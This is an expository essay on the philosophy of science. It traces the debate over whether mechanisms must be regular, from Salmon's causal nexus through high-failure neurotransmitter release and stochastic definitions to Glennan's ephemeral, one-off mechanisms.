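# Regularity, the boundaries of mechanisms, and one-off causal chains

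## The causal nexus and the first definitions of a mechanism, 1984 to 2002

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and interactions, suitably organised, bring about some outcome or behaviour. Biologists look for the mechanism of protein synthesis, and economic historians for the mechanism behind market bubbles. In both fields, describing the mechanism explains what it brings about, which philosophers call the phenomenon. Since the 1990s, philosophers known as the new mechanists have tried to define mechanisms exactly. They have disagreed over whether a mechanism has to work repeatedly, in much the same way each time, or whether a one-off chain of causes can also count.

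The question is hard because events have so many causes. Wesley Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, pointed out that when a baseball breaks a window, air molecules and the sound of the players' shouts are striking the glass too. The ball was hit by a bat, which was swung by a batter, and the history leading up to that swing has no obvious beginning. All of this has some causal connection with the broken window. Someone who asks for the mechanism wants only a small part of it, and a philosopher who uses the word needs to explain which part and why.

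The dispute also depends on the difference between a type, which is a kind that can have many instances, and a token, which is one instance at one place and time. Stuart Glennan (2009), in *Singular and General Causal Relations*, contrasts the claim that heating butter melts it, which is about a type of event, with the claim that the heat he applied to some butter in his kitchen one evening melted that butter, which is about a token.

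For several decades, the leading theory of explanation made no use of mechanisms. It held that one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel gave the theory its most detailed and influential statement.

Critics soon found deductions of the right form that explain nothing. In *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, Christopher Hitchcock (1995) retells Henry Kyburg's example. Someone casts a dissolving spell on a sample of table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the result follows from a true generalisation and a true description of the case. But the spell is irrelevant, since salt dissolves just as well without it.

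### Salmon's causal nexus

Salmon worked for years on cases like the salt. In 1971 he proposed a statistical test, on which a factor is relevant to an outcome only if the outcome's frequency differs with and without it. Hexing fails the test because it makes no difference to how often salt dissolves. By 1984 he had decided that statistics alone were not enough. Hempel had written that explanations show that events fit into a "nomic nexus", a network of laws. In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, Salmon proposed that explanations should instead show how events fit into a causal nexus.

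The causal nexus is the network of crossing causal processes that every event is part of. In Hitchcock's account of Salmon's view, a process is a continuous path through space and time, such as a ball in flight or a moving shadow. Salmon's test for whether a process carries causal influence was whether it could carry a mark. If a pitcher scuffs a baseball with sandpaper, the scuff is still there when the ball arrives, so the ball is a causal process. If someone sweeps a laser across a distant wall and holds a filter over one patch of the wall, the spot of light dims only while it crosses that patch, so the spot is a pseudo-process, which carries no causal influence.

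Salmon called the crossing of two causal processes a causal interaction if it changes both of them lastingly. A car collision is an interaction because both cars end up with bent fenders, but two beams of light that cross continue unchanged, so their crossing is not an interaction.

On this view, to explain an event is to give its position in the network. An explanation can describe the earlier processes and interactions that led to the event, which Salmon called the etiological aspect of explanation, or the smaller processes inside it that make it the kind of event it is, which he called the constitutive aspect.

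Salmon's explanations are primarily explanations of tokens. He wanted to explain a particular event in a particular region of space and time, and the event's position in the causal nexus depends on which processes met on that occasion. The same sequence need never happen again, so a one-off causal chain, a token sequence that belongs to no recurring type, has a place in the nexus just as the most common event in biology does.

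The nexus also has no internal borders. It runs back in time indefinitely, so nobody can fully describe an event's place in it. Glennan (2009) observes in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation* that, in Salmon's account, pragmatic considerations determine which portion an explanation covers. Salmon sometimes called his theory mechanistic, but he never defined a mechanism as something with an inside and an outside.

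### The chalked cue

Hitchcock agreed with Salmon that causal processes are physically real and important, but he objected that describing them leaves out explanatory relevance, which Salmon had found missing from Hempel's account of explanation.

In Hitchcock's example, the cue ball, the eight ball and a corner pocket lie in a straight line on a pool table. A player chalks her cue with blue chalk and strikes the cue ball, leaving a blue spot on it. The cue ball rolls into the eight ball, which drops into the pocket. Salmon's account correctly describes this as an interaction between cue and cue ball, a causal process (the rolling cue ball), an interaction between the two balls, and another process that ends in the pocket. But the stroke gave the cue ball both momentum and a blue spot, and only the momentum affected where the eight ball ended up. Salmon's description doesn't distinguish the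 two, because it identifies only the ball as a causal process, while relevance, as Hitchcock put it, holds between properties and not between regions of space-time.

Hitchcock showed that Salmon's account can't be defended by saying that the relevant properties are the ones that qualify the ball as a causal process. By Salmon's own test, either the blue spot or the ball's new momentum is enough to qualify it, because the ball carries both across the table and so transmits each as a mark.

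In 1994 Salmon replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as momentum, energy and electric charge, whose totals stay constant in a closed system. This excludes the blue chalk spot, since blueness is not a conserved quantity, but it still doesn't separate relevant properties from irrelevant ones. The rolling ball also carries angular momentum and electric charge, and on Hitchcock's analysis neither is relevant to the eight ball's final position. He noticed that our judgements of relevance closely match our judgements about what would have happened otherwise. For example, we judge the blue spot irrelevant, and the ball would still have gone in without it. He did not propose this as a definition of relevance, only that a successful theory should give roughly the same results.

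Salmon conceded the point in 1997. The criticism was sound, he wrote, and what he had described was something like a telephone network with the lines and connections drawn in and the messages left out. His repair was to insist on both of his earlier ideas at once. A factor explains an outcome only if a causal process connects them and the factor is also statistically relevant, which he wrote as an inequality of probabilities:

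P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A and not C)

Here B is the outcome, C the candidate cause and A the background conditions. Neither statistical relevance nor a connecting causal process is enough by itself. Salmon borrowed a case from Ellis Crasnow about a businesswoman who usually catches the eight o'clock bus and makes herself instant coffee at the office. On days when she takes the seven o'clock bus, she finds fresh coffee and a visiting colleague. The early bus is statistically relevant to the fresh coffee, but no causal process connects her boarding it to the brewing. Their common cause is an appointment that her secretary made by telephone the day before. In the window example, by contrast, shouts do reach the pane by a causal process, but panes very rarely shatter when only shouts reach them.

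The phrase "very seldom" matters for the rest of the dispute. Salmon meant the probabilities as objective facts, and he supported his claim about shouts with observed frequencies across many panes. This brought repetition back into a theory that had begun with single events. But for Salmon's purposes only one link has to recur, a fast ball meeting a pane of glass, even if the longer history from the pitch to the broken window is unrepeatable.

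### The problem of grain

A related difficulty is deciding how finely to describe the causes. In Glennan's example, a spy was caught because a mole in the CIA passed information to the KGB. Whether the mole wrote it down, said it aloud or handed over a flash drive makes no difference to the explanation. The causal nexus includes the mole's message at every level of description, down to the particles, and nothing in the nexus determines which level is the right one. Similarly, the firing of a neuron can be treated as a single point in the nexus or, in finer detail, as many processes inside the cell.

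The 1994 revision made this worse, as Glennan notes. A telephone call to the KGB may well involve an exchange of conserved quantities, but those quantities are not why a spy gets caught. Salmon was content to let practical purposes decide what counts as a single process. For some purposes, he wrote, it is a molecule's flight between two collisions, and for others it is the whole flight of a baseball, despite its innumerable collisions with the air. This is a fair description of what investigators do, but it leaves open why some choices of level explain an event and others obscure it.

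### Mechanisms as systems that behave repeatably

The new mechanists changed the unit of analysis to organised systems, and asked what such a system does and how its parts do it. Glennan (1996), in *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, gave arguably the first definition: a mechanism underlying a behaviour is a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts, according to direct causal laws. He wanted parts to be sturdy enough that one could, in principle, take a part out of the mechanism and study its properties elsewhere. He also wanted to explain causation itself, and proposed that, apart from fundamental physics, two events are causally related when a mechanism connects them.

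The word "laws" was a problem because biology has few laws. In *Rethinking Mechanistic Explanation*, Glennan (2002) contrasted mechanisms as complex systems with Salmon's causal nexus, and his new definition replaced laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations". A change-relating generalisation states how a change in a property of one part produces a change in a property of another. It is invariant if it still holds when such changes occur. The idea of invariance came from James Woodward and later developed into a test of what belongs to a mechanism.

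This answers Hitchcock. The required sort of generalisation connects the cue ball's momentum with the eight ball's motion, since a harder hit sends the eight ball off faster, but no such generalisation connects the blue spot with anything the eight ball does. Similarly, a neurotransmitter binds to a receptor because of particular biochemical properties of both molecules, and the generalisation about their binding mentions those properties. Glennan thought the grain problem also disappeared, because one divides a system into parts at whatever level the relevant interactions require. If a part has parts of its own, its workings belong to a further mechanism one level down.

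The tradeoff was a change in what gets explained. A washing machine can wash because someone designed it to, an eye can detect light because of natural selection, and the geyser Old Faithful erupts at intervals because of a geological accident. Glennan counts all three as mechanisms because each has a stable structure and keeps behaving in the same way, with occasional breakdowns. For him, the most important difference from Salmon is that the systems approach explains regular, type-level phenomena. It explains a single event by showing that a mechanism of a known type produced it on that occasion.

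The answer to Hitchcock may not have needed so much regularity. It relies on general facts about single interactions, such as one ball striking another, but doesn't require the whole arrangement of table, player and balls to recur. Glennan later used this distinction to defend causal chains that happen only once.

### The definition of 2000

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized" so that they produce "regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". Most later writers quote this definition, and the article has more than 2,200 citations in Scopus. It covers only neurobiology and molecular biology and leaves open whether the account applies to other sciences.

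Entities are the things in a mechanism, such as neurons, receptors, ions and the bases of DNA. Activities are what these things do, such as binding, opening, diffusing and repelling. Machamer and colleagues held that mechanisms consist of both, and that neither can be reduced to the other. In their example, pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, not because of the penicillin itself. They criticized Glennan's first definition for the same reason. They argued that no law describes the regularities in how proteins bind to regions of DNA, and that describing a mechanism as parts and their interactions leaves out how one thing brings about another.

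For a mechanism to be *organized*, its entities need the right location, structure and orientation, and its activities need the right order, rate and duration. For instance, two neurons must lie close together for the transmitter from one to diffuse to the other.

*Productive* means that each stage has to bring about the next. In a diagram such as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and a complete description has an activity for every arrow. If nobody can name one, the explanation has a gap. Machamer and colleagues granted that some interactions in basic physics might consist only of Salmon's exchanges of conserved quantities, but they said neurobiologists know much more than that about how channels open and molecules bind.

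The "start or set-up" and "finish or termination conditions" in the definition are the states at which a mechanism's operation is taken to begin and end, and they separate it from the rest of the causal nexus. Machamer and colleagues acknowledged the idealisation involved. The start conditions are usually the result of earlier processes, which scientists compress into a single moment and treat as the beginning. The finish conditions are a "privileged endpoint", such as a state of rest or a finished product. An endpoint may be privileged because it is what the investigators set out to understand, or because they regard it as the last stage of one unified process. Both reasons depend on the investigators' interests or judgement, so where a mechanism begins and ends is at least partly a matter of choice, although what happens in between is not.

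### How a neuron releases its transmitter

The usual example is neurotransmitter release. Nerve cells signal to one another across a narrow gap, the synaptic cleft, using chemicals called neurotransmitters. The sending cell stores these in small sacs, called vesicles, at the end of its axon, the long fibre that carries its signals.

The sequence begins when an action potential, a brief electrical change that travels along the axon, reaches the axon's end. Machamer and colleagues describe the electrical stage in detail. At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. The membrane has sodium channels, and part of each channel is a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein with positive charges along it. The spreading voltage change repels these charges, which turns the corkscrew and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then move into the pore, and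 the arrangement of their charges lets sodium through selectively. Sodium flows in and the inside of the cell becomes positive, peaking at about +50 millivolts.

At the axon terminal, the change in voltage opens a different set of channels, which let calcium in. The calcium interacts with proteins there, and vesicles fuse with the cell's outer membrane and release their contents into the cleft. Beate Krickel, in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, matches this sequence to the parts of the definition. The entities include the terminal, the channels, calcium, proteins and vesicles. The activities include opening, interacting and fusing. The organisation consists of the position of the channels in the membrane, the order in which they open and close, and the interactions that lead from one step to the next.

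The start-up conditions are an action potential arriving at a terminal with calcium channels in its membrane and filled vesicles ready, at a suitable temperature and acidity and with no drug interfering. The finish condition is neurotransmitter in the cleft. These are the endpoints of neurotransmitter release, and writers who describe a related phenomenon in the same cell choose different ones. For example, *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall 2016) begins at the dendrites, the branches at the other end of the neuron that receive signals.

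| Phenomenon | Start | Finish | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depolarisation of the axon terminal | Voltage change spreads along the axon | More sodium and a higher voltage inside | Machamer and colleagues |
| Release of neurotransmitter | Action potential reaches the terminal | Transmitter in the cleft | Krickel |
| A neuron's response to incoming transmitter | Transmitter reaches the dendrites | Transmitter leaves the axon terminal | Franklin-Hall |
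| Chemical transmission between two neurons | Sending neuron releases transmitter | Voltage change in the receiving neuron | Machamer and colleagues |

Much stays outside all four. The textbook diagram that Machamer and colleagues reproduce also shows the cell making, transporting and storing its transmitter. These slower processes supply the filled vesicles with which release begins, so anyone describing release takes them for granted. Machamer and colleagues count conditions such as temperature and acidity as part of the set-up, but textbooks omit many of them for simplicity. Molecular neurobiologists also don't normally go down to the quantum physics of chemical bonds, because in their field the activities of molecules and ions count as basic enough.

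A model should also leave out things that happen every time but contribute nothing, and Franklin-Hall doubts that the new mechanists have justified leaving them out. She imagines that whenever transmitter binds to a neuron's receptors, the surrounding membrane vibrates slightly, with no effect on the later steps. A model could say that binding leads to vibration, vibration to the entry of calcium, and calcium to release. It would describe organised parts that change in a dependable order, but it would be wrong for the same reason that the blue chalk example is.

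Franklin-Hall adds two models that describe the causes correctly but still fail to explain. One divides the neuron into four chunks, each a quarter of its length, with each chunk changing the state of the next. The other tracks every atom. The grain problem that Salmon faced therefore remains. New mechanists say that the steps must be causal, the parts natural and the level appropriate, but she finds these standards too thin to separate good models from bad ones.

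A defender of the 2000 definition could reply that the vibration produces nothing, so the word "productive" already excludes it. Franklin-Hall answers that the definition then depends on a theory of causation to determine what counts as productive, and many new mechanists borrow theirs from elsewhere. Salmon's generation had hoped to explain causation by means of mechanisms, whereas new mechanisms, as she describes them, are themselves held together by causes.

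Her example also shows that regularity alone cannot separate relevant steps from idle ones. She stipulates that the vibration follows every exposure to transmitter, so it is as regular as the relevant steps, and even the strictest regularity requirement would not exclude it. Machamer and colleagues could accept this, since they held that activities explain and that activities sustain regularities. But then the word "regular" must be in their definition for some reason other than to exclude idle steps.

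### A mechanism for something, and a regular one

The new mechanists did agree on how to begin drawing a mechanism's boundary. They held that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces this principle to Stuart Kauffman in 1971, and some writers call it Glennan's Law. What lies inside a mechanism therefore depends on what is relevant to its phenomenon. For example, loading vesicles with transmitter is part of the mechanism by which a cell stores transmitter, but not part of the mechanism by which the same cell releases it from the same vesicles.

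This principle supplies something that Salmon's nexus lacked, but it does not settle whether mechanisms must recur. If the phenomenon is neurotransmitter release in general, the mechanism must also be general, since it has to account for release in many cells on many occasions. If the phenomenon is a single event, the principle can pick out the parts relevant to that event without implying that they will ever combine again. The early definitions were meant for the general case. Their examples were synapses, protein synthesis and DNA replication, which biologists study as types.

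Machamer and colleagues called a mechanism regular if it works in the same way "always or for the most part" "under the same conditions". On this reading, the entire run from start-up to finish repeats, not only its separate links. "Under the same conditions" allows for a cell that is too cold or full of a drug. "For the most part" allows for some failures even when conditions are right, and Glennan likewise described mechanisms as regular but not without exceptions. Machamer and colleagues compared this regularity to that of a law, where the same cause has the same effect, and held that it is not accidental, because productive activities join each stage to the next.

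The phrase "always or for the most part" conflates frequency with reliability. A sequence is frequent if it has many instances, and reliable if it usually reaches its end once it has started. An old car that starts on one cold morning in five has a mechanism that runs often but seldom succeeds. The phrase requires reliability, but neurotransmitter release, the example on which much of this literature depends, fails more often than it succeeds.

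## Mechanisms that usually fail: the case against requiring regularity, 2004 to 2011

In *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations* (2005), Jim Bogen, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, used failures of this kind to argue against Machamer and colleagues' requirement that mechanisms be regular, though he agreed with them that mechanisms are systems of entities engaged in productive activities. He was also arguing against a broader view he called Regularism, which holds that regularities, actual or counterfactual, are essential to the difference between a cause and a coincidence, and that a causal explanation has to include generalisations describing them.

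Krickel credits Bogen's paper with starting the debate over how regular mechanisms must be. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. According to the definition of 2000, a mechanism works in the same way always or for the most part under the same conditions.
2. The mechanism of neurotransmitter release fails more often than it succeeds, even when the start-up conditions hold.
3. Neuroscientists still regard it as the mechanism of release, and they use it to explain release.
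4. To save the definition, one has to suppose that hidden regularities account for the failures, so that a complete description of the conditions would separate the successes from the failures.
5. The evidence does not establish that such regularities exist. Believing in them is "an article of faith".
6. A definition of mechanisms should therefore leave room for some that work irregularly.

Krickel, who calls such cases high-failure mechanisms, adds some support for the third step. Neuroscientists accept the explanation of release without knowing what causes the failures, and they would accept it whether or not they expected a more detailed description to remove the failures. Finding out why a mechanism fails may be an ideal of research, but researchers don't need the answer before they call it a mechanism.

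Bogen needs only a non-negligible chance that some mechanisms are indeterministic, since he thinks a philosophical account shouldn't depend on their all being deterministic. The fourth step is easier to dispute. Bogen writes as though causes that operate indeterministically also operate irregularly, but they need not. Nobody can predict when a particular radium atom will decay, yet half of any large sample decays in about 1,600 years. A defender of regularity could accept that release is a matter of chance and look for regularity in the probabilities.

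### How often release fails

The figure usually cited for the argument is 10%. Holly Andersen, summarizing the debate later in *What Would Hume Say?*, writes that only about 10% of vesicles release their transmitter when the start-up conditions are right. Krickel states the argument without a percentage, and it doesn't need one, because any success rate below one half would be enough.

Physiologists agree that release usually fails. According to Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, action potentials fail to trigger release "more often than not". Their claim is about impulses, though, and Andersen's figure is about vesicles. The difference matters because a terminal may have several vesicles ready at once. If each of n vesicles has a chance p of releasing its contents when an impulse arrives, and they act independently, then

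P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each ready vesicle has a 10% chance of releasing its transmitter, a terminal with five ready vesicles releases some transmitter on about 41% of impulses. With seven, it does so on about 52% and would no longer count as a high-failure mechanism. So the 10% figure doesn't by itself support Bogen's second step, but the finding about impulses does.

The rate also varies. Krickel quotes a 2009 review by Tiago Branco and Kevin Staras, who report that the terminals contributing to one connection can have quite different release probabilities, and that these can change over time. More recent models include this variation. In *Inferring synaptic transmission from the stochastic dynamics of the quantal content*, Vahdat, Gambrell and colleagues treat the docking of vesicles at the membrane, their undocking and their fusion as chance events with varying probabilities.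 In such a model, an impulse can fail to trigger release because no vesicle has docked or because a docked one does not fuse.

None of this shows whether the chances are real, because a probability in a model can stand for variation that nobody has measured. Conversely, Bogen notes in a later paper that epidemiologists and social scientists often use deterministic models, which attribute every failure to unmeasured factors, while believing that the causes they study are probabilistic. The physiology therefore supports the claim that release usually fails, but like Bogen, it leaves open whether there are hidden regularities.

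### Causes that work in the single case

The argument so far would appeal even to someone with no particular theory of causation, but Bogen had one. Peter Machamer, who co-wrote the 2000 definition, had defended a similar theory in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes both as activity-based accounts. These accounts identify specific productive activities, such as pulling or firing, rather than one general notion of causation, and they usually look to science to determine what the activities are. On this view, a cause produces its effect on a particular occasion through what it does on that occasion, and whether the same thing happens on other occasions is a separate question.

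Bogen (2008), in *Causally productive activities*, takes this view from Elizabeth Anscombe, who set it out in her inaugural lecture at Cambridge in the early 1970s. Anscombe argued that if one thing comes from another, it doesn't follow that everything like the first comes from something like the second. If that is also true, it is "an additional fact". She also denied that causes make their effects inevitable. In Bogen's example, a batter hits a home run over the centre-field fence. Nothing interferes with the ball, but something could have, so the hit causes the ball to clear the fence without making this inevitable. An impulse that does release transmitter can be a cause in the same sense, however many similar impulses release none.

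Suppose a tent collapses as the wind rises. The wind may have caused the collapse, or the two may only have coincided. As Bogen reads Anscombe, the difference is that in the first case the wind blew the tent down. Bogen admits this sounds banal, but it has a controversial consequence. If general words like "cause" and "produce" get their meaning from specific ones like "scrape", "burn" and "knock over", then no general definition of production can tell us which activities are productive.

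Followers of David Hume would object that nobody perceives one event producing another, only one event following another, so the idea of production must reduce to observed regularities. Bogen replies that people have a concept of grammar without being able to see or hear grammar. He also cites experiments by P. L. Harris and colleagues, in which three- and four-year-olds understood that a leaking pen inks your hands, that a pen of another colour would do the same, and that a pencil would not. The children seem to reason with quite specific causal concepts. This evidence concerns how people think about causes, so a Humean could accept it and still hold that causation itself is nothing more than regularity.

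### Which features of an activity matter

The activity view also has to account for irrelevant factors, like the spell on the dissolving salt. Bogen applies it to a similar case from Salmon, in which John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The chemicals in the pills suppress the hormones needed to release eggs, thicken the cervical mucus to block sperm, make the uterine lining unsuitable for a fertilised egg, and kill sperm. Jones has no ovaries or uterus for them to act on. Woodward would say that the pills are irrelevant because Jones would not have become pregnant without them. Bogen answers that anyone who knows enough biology to be sure of that already knows why the pills are irrelevant.

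This reply works for Jones because the relevant activities never take place in his body. The chalked cue is harder because the stroke is productive, and naming the activity does not identify which of its features mattered. Bogen could split the stroke into two activities, pushing the ball and marking it, and say that only the pushing was productive. But he would be splitting it there because the push affects where the eight ball goes and the mark does not, which is the judgement the account was meant to explain.

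Woodward made a complaint of this kind in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists it with two others, that activity-based accounts don't explain further what activities are and that they can't make sense of effects to which many genes contribute. In *Mechanisms revisited* (2011), Woodward argues that accounts restricted to what actually happens cannot replace the idea of making a difference in describing how a mechanism behaves. He was answering the philosopher Waskan, but the point also bears on Bogen.

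Bogen concedes that he has no general test. He says that productive activities have in common only that each resembles some of the others in features that are causally relevant to their effects, and that there should be no universal criterion of causal relevance. In his view, scientists settle relevance case by case, using what they know about the things involved. His main illustration is the long dispute over how nerves inhibit muscles. T. L. Brunton thought that inhibition occurs when excitatory impulses from different nerves interfere with one another, as rays of light can. Charles Sherrington rejected such theories on physiological evidence that a nerve impulse is not the kind of wave that interferes. William McDougall proposed that one nerve inhibits another by draining some sort of force out of it. Researchers dropped this theory too when they could not make the details fit.

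These disputes depended on facts about nerves, and philosophers' definitions of a cause were of little use in them. Still, some of the evidence has the form that Woodward describes, in which someone changes one thing to see what else changes. W. H. Gaskell found that stimulating one set of nerves slowed the heart and stimulating another made it beat faster. To show that the slowing was not exhaustion, he pointed out that an exhausted heart muscle needs rest before it becomes fully active again, while an inhibited one does not.

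Bogen grants that experimenters repeat their work in the hope of uniform results, and that practical uses of causal knowledge depend on regularities. He denies only that regularities are what makes something a cause. This position is consistent, but it means that much of what we know about productive activities comes from their repetition.

### Unreliable mechanisms and unrepeated ones

"Mechanisms need not be regular" can mean that mechanisms may be unreliable or that they need not recur at all. Writers often treat these as one claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia, for instance, explains that the minimal definition now in general use omits regularity so that it covers mechanisms that "work only once or irregularly".

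Neurotransmitter release supports only the claim about unreliability. It is one of the most frequently repeated processes in any animal with a nervous system, so even with a low success rate it runs to completion an enormous number of times. Physiologists establish such a failure rate by observing many runs. Someone who insisted that every mechanism must recur, but allowed any failure rate, could accept everything Bogen says about release.

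The claim that mechanisms need not recur depends on Anscombe's view of causation. If the wind can blow down one tent whether or not it ever blows down another, a chain of such causes can be causal without being repeated. But this doesn't make the chain a mechanism, because everything in Salmon's causal nexus is causal and a mechanism is only part of the nexus. A defender of regularity can agree with Anscombe about causation and still say that a causal chain has to recur before it counts as a mechanism. For this reason, Andersen (2011), in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, separates the argument from scientific examples from the argument from the metaphysics of causation. She thinks it matters more that mechanisms serve as a model of scientific explanation than that they supply a theory of causes.

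### Natural selection as a test case

Everyone in the debate took neurotransmitter release to be a mechanism, but the status of natural selection was less certain. Biologists commonly call it a mechanism, and a general account of mechanisms in biology that left it out would have a large gap. In *Thinking About Evolutionary Mechanisms*, Skipper and Millstein (2004) described natural selection and compared their description with the definitions of mechanism given by Glennan and by Machamer and colleagues. They concluded that neither definition captured natural selection.

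Regularity was one of the difficulties. Suppose a drought leaves the birds on an island with only hard seeds to eat. Birds with deep beaks are more likely to survive, and if their chicks inherit the deep beaks, the next generation will probably have deeper beaks on average. But a storm might by chance kill most of the deep-beaked birds, especially if there are few of them, so two islands that start out alike can end up with different birds. Another difficulty was production. It is not obvious what activity a drought engages in, since a drought is largely an absence of rain.

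Whether natural selection recurs depends on how one describes it. Differential survival that leads to adaptation has happened countless times, in every kind of organism, but the history of one population of birds in one drought happens only once. This problem is less acute in the example of release, because vesicles all fuse with membranes in much the same way. With selection, biologists often care about the particular history of a population as well as the general process.

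Skipper and Millstein thought that the new mechanists had the resources for an account of mechanisms that would include natural selection, and in 2008 Benjamin Barros tried to provide one. He accepted many of their points but argued that selection is a stochastic mechanism, one that produces its outcome only with some probability, and that it explains adaptation. He was not defending irregular mechanisms, since he used probabilities to keep regularity while admitting that selection does not always have the same result. Krickel quotes him as holding that "[s]ome degree of regularity is necessary to make predictive explanations".

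### A definition with chances in it

Lane DesAutels (2011), in *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms*, extended this approach to mechanisms in general. DesAutels argued that if mechanisms have to be fully regular, too few processes will qualify for the concept to be interesting or useful, but that if the definition does not appeal to regularity at all, mechanisms can no longer ground predictions or support strategies for intervention. DesAutels concluded that the new mechanists should adopt a stochastic characterisation.

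There is good support for the claim that requiring strict regularity would leave too few things counting as mechanisms. DesAutels's dissertation, *Mechanism and Chance*, lists synaptic transmission, protein synthesis, DNA replication, Mendelian inheritance and natural selection as probabilistic phenomena. The first three were stock examples for the new mechanists, and neurotransmitter release does not meet even the looser standard of working "for the most part".

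The other half of the dilemma depends largely on what a definition is for. Leaving regularity out of the definition of "mechanism" does not make protein synthesis any less dependable, and biologists could go on predicting and intervening as before. DesAutels's worry makes more sense if it concerns what we learn when someone tells us that a process is a mechanism. If the word doesn't imply regularity, we can't infer from it that a drug that blocked the process in one patient will block it in the next. Bogen could accept this. He already holds that practical uses of causal knowledge depend on regularities, and he could say that we need to discover them separately in each case.

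The stochastic definition answers much of Bogen's argument from neurotransmitter release. It counts release as a mechanism despite the failures, without requiring anyone to believe in hidden conditions that explain them. In effect, it revises the definition to meet his criticism of the phrase "always or for the most part". It may not go far enough for him, though. Release probabilities differ between terminals and change over time. If these changes depend on the state of the terminal, there is still a regularity at that level. But if some of them followed no pattern at all, a philosopher who insisted on a regularity in the chances would be open to the same charge of relying on faith.

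The definition's implications for chains that happen only once are less clear, because they depend on what a chance is. In the dissertation, DesAutels considers several theories, on which chances might be degrees of belief, frequencies in an actual or hypothetical series of runs, or the probabilities in the best overall system for describing the world, a view associated with David Lewis. For mechanisms, DesAutels rejects all of these in favour of propensities, which are tendencies of a set-up to produce some outcomes over others. *Toward a propensity interpretation of stochastic mechanism for the life sciences* (DesAutels 2015) argues that this makes a mechanism's chanciness an objective property that scientists can investigate and quantify, without treating the propensity as a further cause.

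If chances are actual frequencies, a chain that runs once has a success rate of either 0% or 100%, and it makes little sense to call it stochastic. But if chances are propensities, as DesAutels prefers, a single run can have a chance of success between those extremes. An arrangement of parts that is never repeated could have a one-in-ten tendency to reach its end, just as a vesicle might. This reading therefore leaves room for one-off mechanisms, and anyone who wants to exclude them has to require recurrence separately.

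## Chains that happen once: Glennan's ephemeral mechanisms, from 2009

Glennan's definitions of 1996 and 2002 covered stable systems, such as washing machines and eyes, but left out chains that happen once. In his 2009 paper on historical explanation, he argued that many events result from chance and passing circumstances, and that the processes behind these events are mechanisms too. He called them ephemeral mechanisms.

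For Glennan, an explanation is historical if it describes how a particular event came about. A geologist who explains how one valley formed gives a historical explanation, as does a historian who explains the collapse of the British Empire. An explanation of how market bubbles form in general is not historical, even if a historian gives it.

Historical explanations are usually narratives, and Glennan thought that theories of narrative had the same gaps as Salmon's theory of the causal nexus. Hempel claimed in 1942 that a general law must cover each link in a narrative. Defenders of narrative replied that a historian can see that one event produced another without knowing any such law. But this reply leaves open which features of the earlier event mattered. Narratives also change scale abruptly. An account of the Confederate defeat at Gettysburg may go from one commander's state of mind to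 the movements of whole divisions, and a theory of narrative should explain why such shifts make sense.

### The death of Roland Barthes

Glennan defines an ephemeral mechanism as a collection of interacting parts that meets three conditions:

1. Direct, invariant, change-relating generalisations describe the interactions between the parts.
2. The arrangement of the parts may be due to chance or to outside factors.
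3. The arrangement is short-lived and unstable, and is not an instance of a multiply realised type, meaning a type that has many instances.

The condition on interactions comes from his definition of 2002. The other two drop the assumption that the parts belong to a lasting system.

His main example is the death of the French literary critic Roland Barthes in 1980. A laundry truck hit Barthes as he crossed a Paris street on his way home from a lunch with François Mitterrand, the future president of France. In Glennan's account, the parts of the mechanism are Barthes, Mitterrand, the other guests, the traffic lights and pavements along the route, and the truck. Nothing held these parts together, since Barthes did not regularly have lunch with Mitterrand, and a small difference in timing or position would have saved him.

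An ephemeral mechanism need not arise by chance. Glennan imagines that rival critics had planned the death and that the truck driver and the waiters were working for them. The meeting with the truck would then have been no accident, but the arrangement would still have been brief and unrepeated. Veli Virmajoki (2021), in *Dust in the Wind*, finds it hard to see why the definition mentions chance. The definition says only that the arrangement *may* be due to chance, so only the other two conditions restrict what counts as an ephemeral mechanism.

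The collision was an ordinary kind of event, although the arrangement that led to it was unusual. The truck injured Barthes because it was solid and had a great deal of momentum, not because of the laundry's name painted on its side. We know this from the general facts that heavier or faster vehicles injure people more severely and that repainting a vehicle makes no difference. Glennan had already answered Hitchcock's example of the chalked cue this way, and here he applies the same answer to an arrangement that occurred only once.

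He uses the same general facts to choose the level of description. The bumper may have been the part that touched Barthes, but a bumper on its own doesn't have enough momentum to cause such injuries. It moves with the rest of the truck, so the description should mention the whole truck.

### What has to recur

In an ephemeral mechanism, only the individual links have to be of a recurring kind, whereas the 2000 definition requires the entire run from start-up to finish to repeat. People often walk home from lunch, and vehicles often hit pedestrians, but that particular combination of lunch, walk and truck need never happen again.

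Glennan (2014), in *Aspects of Human Historiographic Explanation*, applies this to the battle of Antietam, fought in Maryland in September 1862, during the American Civil War. A few days before the battle, a Union corporal resting in a field found an envelope with three cigars inside, wrapped in a sheet of paper. The sheet contained the orders by which the Confederate general Robert E. Lee had divided his army. Nobody could have predicted this discovery, but the response was routine. The corporal's superiors passed the orders up to General George McClellan, whose staff checked that they were genuine, and McClellan moved his army to catch Lee's divided forces.

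The recurring kind can be very narrow. McClellan waited 18 hours before his troops set out, and on the day of the battle he kept a third of his forces in reserve because he believed he was outnumbered, though he had about twice as many soldiers as Lee. Glennan explains these decisions by McClellan's habit of overestimating the enemy, which he had also shown in earlier battles. This generalisation covers only one man, but it can still explain his decisions because it describes how he behaved on many occasions.

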